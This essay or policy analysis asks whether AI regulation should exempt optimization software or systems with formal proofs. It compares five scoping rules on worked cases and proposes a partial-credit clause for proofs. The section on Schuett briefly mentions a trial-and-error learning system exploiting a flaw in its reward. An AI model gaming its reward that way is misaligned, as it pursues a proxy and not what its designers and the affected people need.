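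She wants high-stakes algorithms tested and the results made public, whatever the method, and does not ask for an exemption. An exemption for formal guarantees would also reward the wrong thing, because a black box with a conformal step would qualify as easily as a model that fits on an index card. It could also make optimization models worse. One team that Lawless and colleagues interviewed had a model that ran for over 24 hours, so the team split it into stages and added heuristics, which usually means giving up proof that the overall solution is optimal. If an exemption had depended on that proof, the team could have deleted difficult constraints until the solver finished, which would have given them a provably optimal answer to an easier problem.

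Rudin allows exceptions to her ban, including one for cases where "humans can easily check the result". This resembles partial credit, because it would excuse a developer from using an interpretable model but not from testing.

The last argument is that optimization does not share the known faults of machine learning. Decision Management Community's *AI is not equal to ML* quotes an article by Alain Chabrier, who works on optimization at IBM, which says that concerns about the fairness and explainability of machine learning "do not apply to Decision Optimization". A solver with handwritten rules indeed can't absorb discrimination from past decisions, because it isn't trained on them.

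A method proven to be optimal can still discriminate. Suppose a bank knows that every applicant will repay. It earns 5% of each loan and spends €300 on paperwork, so a loan of €20,000 earns €700 and a loan of €5,000 loses €50. A solver that maximizes profit will reject every small loan, and with them most applicants from neighborhoods where people borrow small sums, even though the predictions are perfect and the solution is optimal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out more generally that a loan decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's strategy as well as on the predicted repayment. INFORMS, which has an interest in defending optimization, recommends adding fairness constraints or weights to models to reduce biased decisions, which implies that optimization is not fair by default.

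### The case against

Ellul (2022), a computer scientist who also worked for Malta's technology regulator, thinks the law should regulate software by its use, regardless of its method. In *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*, he asks whether a bank should escape scrutiny of its loan decisions by programming them without AI. He also considers quantum computers, which might one day solve some problems by checking every possible answer. Ellul would still regulate such a method, even though few people would call it AI and it would come with the strongest possible guarantee that no better answer exists.

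Supporters of an exemption can answer that methods do differ in risk. Schuett, for example, criticizes the EU's 2021 draft for treating recruiting systems the same whether they use simple statistics or machine learning. Ellul accepts that different methods need different kinds of evidence, but he would address those differences in technical guidelines rather than in the law's scope.

Any exemption also encourages the relabeling that Minimize Regret warned about. A webinar advertised in Process Excellence Network's *Building trust in decisions* (2025) called mathematical optimization "the branch of AI" that makes decisions transparent and explainable. A company could market a product as AI in this way and still describe it as mathematics in its compliance documents.

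Relabeling at least leaves the software unchanged. A developer can also wrap a neural network in an optimization problem. Suppose f is a network that sets an applicant's salary from a description a. The developer asks a solver to

minimize (x − f(a))²

The best x is f(a), with a gap of zero. Any numerical output of any network is a provably optimal solution to a problem like this one.

An inspector would probably notice such a crude trick, but respectable versions exist. INFORMS cites research that embeds trained networks in integer programs, often for good reasons. Take a network built from units that compute y = max(0, z). A solver can represent each unit with one yes-or-no variable b and a constant M larger than any value z can take, positive or negative:

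y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − b), y ≤ M·b

These inequalities force y to equal z when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0. An employer could then use the solver to find the 20 applicants with the highest total score from a trained network, subject to a budget. The solver would prove that no other group of 20 within the budget has a higher total score, even if the network had learned to mark down women.

An exemption for valid proofs requires someone to decide which proofs are valid. If the vendor decides, the exemption depends on the vendor's word. If the regulator decides, it has to do the same work as under partial credit, and then loses its power to ask questions once the system is exempt. Even then, checking a proof can't show whether the model fits the workplace. An optimization consultant who spoke to Lawless and colleagues feared that people without training in the field would build models and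 get "the wrong answer and not know it".

An exemption is also permanent, whereas a guarantee applies only while its assumptions hold. A conformal guarantee that was valid in January 2020 could have been useless by April, after the pandemic changed the data. A legislator could make the exemption conditional on those assumptions, but someone would then have to monitor them and report failures. The exempt vendor would have new duties, so the exemption would become a complicated form of partial credit.

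Proofs have also become much easier to produce. An AI system that can verify a compression library can easily prove that a credit score always lies between 0 and 1,000, or that benefits software never crashes. Both are formal guarantees, but neither protects anyone from a wrong decision. If the law rewards any guarantee, vendors will supply the ones that are easiest to prove. The same progress could help regulators, who can now reasonably ask for proofs that would once have taken years to write, but they have to specify the property they want proved.

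### Do AI laws need a definition of AI?

Several scholars would avoid the dispute by dropping "AI" as the test of what a law covers. Casey and Lemley argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that nobody has produced a decent definition of AI or robots, and that laws written with one machine in mind have accidentally covered others. If a definition is unavoidable, they want it to be short-lived and to come from regulators, who can change it faster than legislators. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) warns of the opposite error, in which policymakers picture humanlike machines and overlook automated systems already in use, a group that included Robodebt.

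Schuett argues that a legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and that it should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough for new technology. He finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. He proposes that lawmakers define the risk instead of AI, by combining a technique, an application and a capability. His example is a law on facial recognition that is based on supervised learning and used for police work.

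This is more precise, but including the technique in the combination brings back the old loophole, because police could switch to a method outside the list and keep identifying faces. Schuett includes techniques because some risks depend on them, as when a system that learns by trial and error exploits a flaw in its reward. A legislator can address such risks with an extra duty for that technique and still base the law's coverage on use.

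Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, are less concerned about where the boundary lies. They think the AI Act's definition mainly establishes what regulators have authority over and gives little guidance on what to inspect. They suggest dividing every system into its decision model, its data and its interface. For a rota, a proof would establish something about the decision model, but not whether the staff records are right or whether a head nurse understands the screen.

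Some people who want less regulation also support neutral rules. CEPA, a think tank, favors them because they let people choose the most efficient method, whether human, machine or both. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* describes neutrality as a guiding principle of EU technology law, under which legislation should focus on effects and not favor any technology. An exemption for optimization would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

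Bezerra and colleagues want the opposite remedy, a definition that lists techniques only AI systems use. Their concern about breadth is fair. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act covers any computational process whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment" and excludes only passive computing infrastructure. Taken alone, that definition could include a restaurant's reservation system. But a legislator can narrow such a definition by listing the decisions that matter, as Colorado did, without naming any techniques.

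### Five rules applied to five cases

The choice comes down to five rules:

- *Exemption by technique* removes mathematical optimization, classical statistics and fixed rules from the AI law.
- *Exemption by guarantee* removes any system with a valid formal guarantee.
- *Partial credit* accepts a proof as evidence for the duty it bears on. It needs some other rule to decide who has duties, and here it is combined with use-based scope.
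- *Use-based scope* covers any software used for listed purposes, such as managing workers, paying benefits or treating patients, and gives proofs no formal weight.
- *No special treatment* leaves an existing AI law as it is. The comparison assumes a law like the EU's, which covers systems that infer.

To test the exemptions fairly, suppose every system has the best proof it could reasonably get. The satellite operator's solver allocates bandwidth using a learned traffic forecast and provably never exceeds capacity. A warehouse's shift scheduler also uses a learned forecast, and its rotas have a proven optimality gap of at most 1%. Verifiers have proved that Robodebt's program and the liver score's software calculate their formulas correctly. A neural network that checks skin photographs for cancer has a proof that its label for each of 1,000 test images stays the same under small changes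 to the image.

A *wrongful exemption* leaves people without protection they need, and a *needless burden* makes a company do work that protects nobody.

| Case | Exemption by technique | Exemption by guarantee | Partial credit | Use-based scope | No special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite bandwidth | Rightly exempt | Rightly exempt | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered, but a needless burden of legal analysis |
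| Shift scheduler | Wrongful exemption | Wrongful exemption | Covered, with credit for the rest rule | Covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests | Probably covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests |
| Robodebt | Wrongful exemption | Wrongful exemption | Covered, with credit for the arithmetic | Covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests | Wrongful exemption |
| Liver score | Wrongful exemption | Wrongful exemption | Covered, with credit for the calculation | Covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests | Disputed, so possibly a wrongful exemption |
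| Skin-cancer network | Covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests | Wrongful exemption | Covered, with credit for stability on the images checked | Covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests | Covered, with a needless burden of repeated tests |

The satellite system and the shift scheduler have the same design, a learned forecast that feeds a solver. No rule based on technique can treat them differently. If it tolerates learned forecasts, it wrongly exempts the scheduler, and if it doesn't, it needlessly burdens the satellite operator. A rule based on guarantees has the same difficulty, because the satellite system's proof is no better than the scheduler's. They differ in that one allocates bandwidth and the other allocates people's working hours. (The use could also change the satellite result. Theodorou expects satellite networks to become critical infrastructure, and a system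 that carries emergency calls might need some duties.)

Exemption by guarantee does worst, with four wrongful exemptions. It is the only rule that exempts the skin-cancer network, even though the proof doesn't show that any label is right. The needless burdens in the table are much less serious than the wrongful exemptions. Rerunning tests on a rest rule might take an engineer a few days, whereas Robodebt issued false debts to hundreds of thousands of people.

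Partial credit has no entry of either kind, mainly because of use-based scope. The credit itself only saves some tests, and the regulator needs staff who can judge proofs. If few vendors would apply for credit, use-based scope alone is almost as good and much simpler to run. Credit becomes worthwhile when tests are expensive, as in aviation, or when they can't show what a proof can, such as the absence of a rare but dangerous failure.

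### A partial-credit clause

A legislator could add the following to a law with use-based scope:

1. A provider may use a formal proof as evidence that a system meets a duty under this law, but only so far as the proved property is what the duty requires of the system in use.
2. The provider must state in plain language the property, the permitted chance of failure, every assumption, and the version of the software and hardware that the proof covers.
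3. The provider must give the regulator, on request, the proof and everything needed to check it independently.
4. For each assumption, the provider must specify a measurement and a limit. The deployer must take that measurement while the system is in use.
5. If a measurement exceeds its limit, or the deployer does not take it, the credit ends immediately for every output that depends on that assumption. The provider and deployer must then meet the duty by other means until the assumption holds again.
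6. All other duties continue to apply.

The monitoring in paragraph 4 has a precedent in practice. The consultant whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed builds a "data validator" that flags inputs that break one of the model's assumptions. Some assumptions, such as the soundness of a proof checker, are hard to measure daily. For those, the measurement could be the number of newly reported bugs, with a limit of zero.

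### The shift scheduler under the clause

Suppose the warehouse pays its staff by the hour. On Monday the network forecasts 12,000 parcels, and each person can comfortably handle 200 in a shift, so the solver schedules 60 people. The vendor asks for credit for three proved properties.

| Property | Assumptions to measure | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has at least 11 hours between shifts | People work the hours on the rota, and the software rechecks every manual change | Replaces tests of the rest rule |
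| Nobody has to handle more than 220 parcels on Monday | At most 13,200 parcels arrive, all 60 people come to work, and they share the work evenly | Counts as a control for the risk of overwork |
| The rota costs at most about 1% more than the cheapest one | The forecast is right | None |

The case for credit is clearest for the rest rule because the rule is a constraint, so every rota the solver returns satisfies it, however bad the forecast is. The deployer can check the assumption that staff work the scheduled hours by comparing the rota with clock-in and clock-out times.

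With 60 people handling up to 220 parcels each, the workload limit is 60 · 220 = 13,200 parcels. The forecast affects this limit only by determining how many people are scheduled, so the deployer doesn't need to understand the network. Staff can count the parcels and people. If two people call in sick, the limit falls to 58 · 220 = 12,760.

The 1% gap, which the vendor probably advertises most, doesn't justify an exemption, because no duty to protect workers requires the lowest wage bill. The gap is also a poor guide to the rota's real cost, because it leaves out forecasting errors. If a shift costs €150, the planned rota costs €9,000, and the gap allows at most €90 of waste. If 10% more parcels arrive than the network predicted, the warehouse needs 66 people and must cover the six extra shifts with overtime at €225 each. The day then costs €10,350, which is €450 more than with a correct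 forecast. If 10% fewer parcels arrive, six people have nothing to do and the warehouse wastes €900. A 10% forecasting error therefore costs five to ten times as much as the gap allows.

On the day of a big sale, 15,000 parcels arrive, which is 250 for each of the 60 people, so the credit for the workload limit ends. The manager has to protect the staff another way, such as bringing in agency workers or leaving some parcels until Tuesday. The credit for the rest rule continues because it doesn't depend on the number of parcels.

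If the manager instead keeps ten people until 10 p.m. and they are due back at 6 a.m., they would have only eight hours of rest, so the credit for the rest rule ends for them. The credit returns once the software has moved their next shift to 9 a.m. or later and checked the new rota.

The clause does not change the other duties. The vendor still has to show that the forecast's training data are suitable. The warehouse still has to tell workers that software draws up the rota, let them challenge it, and check whether some groups lose more hours than others.

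### How a vendor could game the clause

The easiest trick is to prove something that only resembles the duty. A vendor could prove that the *average* rest between shifts is at least 11 hours, which allows one person 16 hours and another only six. Paragraph 1 should rule this out, but a busy official might miss the word "average". Regulators or standards bodies can prevent this by publishing the exact property that must be proved for each duty, as an inequality if possible, before anyone applies.

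A vendor could also choose measurements that never reach their limits. Suppose 11,000 parcels arrive on each of Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, 15,000 on Wednesday and 12,000 on Friday. The weekly average is 12,000, which is what the network forecast for each day. A vendor that measures only the average would report a perfect week, although everyone had to handle 250 parcels on Wednesday. The measurement has to cover the same period as the property, which here is a single day.

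A harmful step is harder to detect when it is moved outside the proof. Before the solver starts, a second network could score workers for "reliability" and remove the lowest scorers from the staff list. The proof would still be valid for everyone on the list, but it would not cover the people who lost their shifts. To prevent this, the regulator should require the proven property to cover the whole process, from the full list of employees to the rota they receive, and should ask what happens to the data before they reach the solver.

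The vendor might prove the rest rule for a strict version of the model and then ship one that allows the rule to be broken for a penalty. An option to turn hard rules into penalties, like the one at the University of Yamanashi Hospital, is sensible if planners know about it. But in a warehouse, if the penalty for a short rest were €50 and overtime cost €225, the solver would break the rule whenever that saved money, and would correctly report the result as optimal. Paragraph 2 ties the credit to a particular version, so the regulator should run its checker on rotas from the software in use, including rotas from the busiest weeks.

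Finally, a vendor could use AI to write 400 proofs and send them to an office with two specialists. Most would be correct but irrelevant, and the specialists might approve the rest to clear the backlog. A regulator can limit each application to one property per duty, require certificates in a standard format, and charge the vendor for an independent check. It should give no credit until that check is complete, so that submitting too many proofs only delays the vendor's own application.
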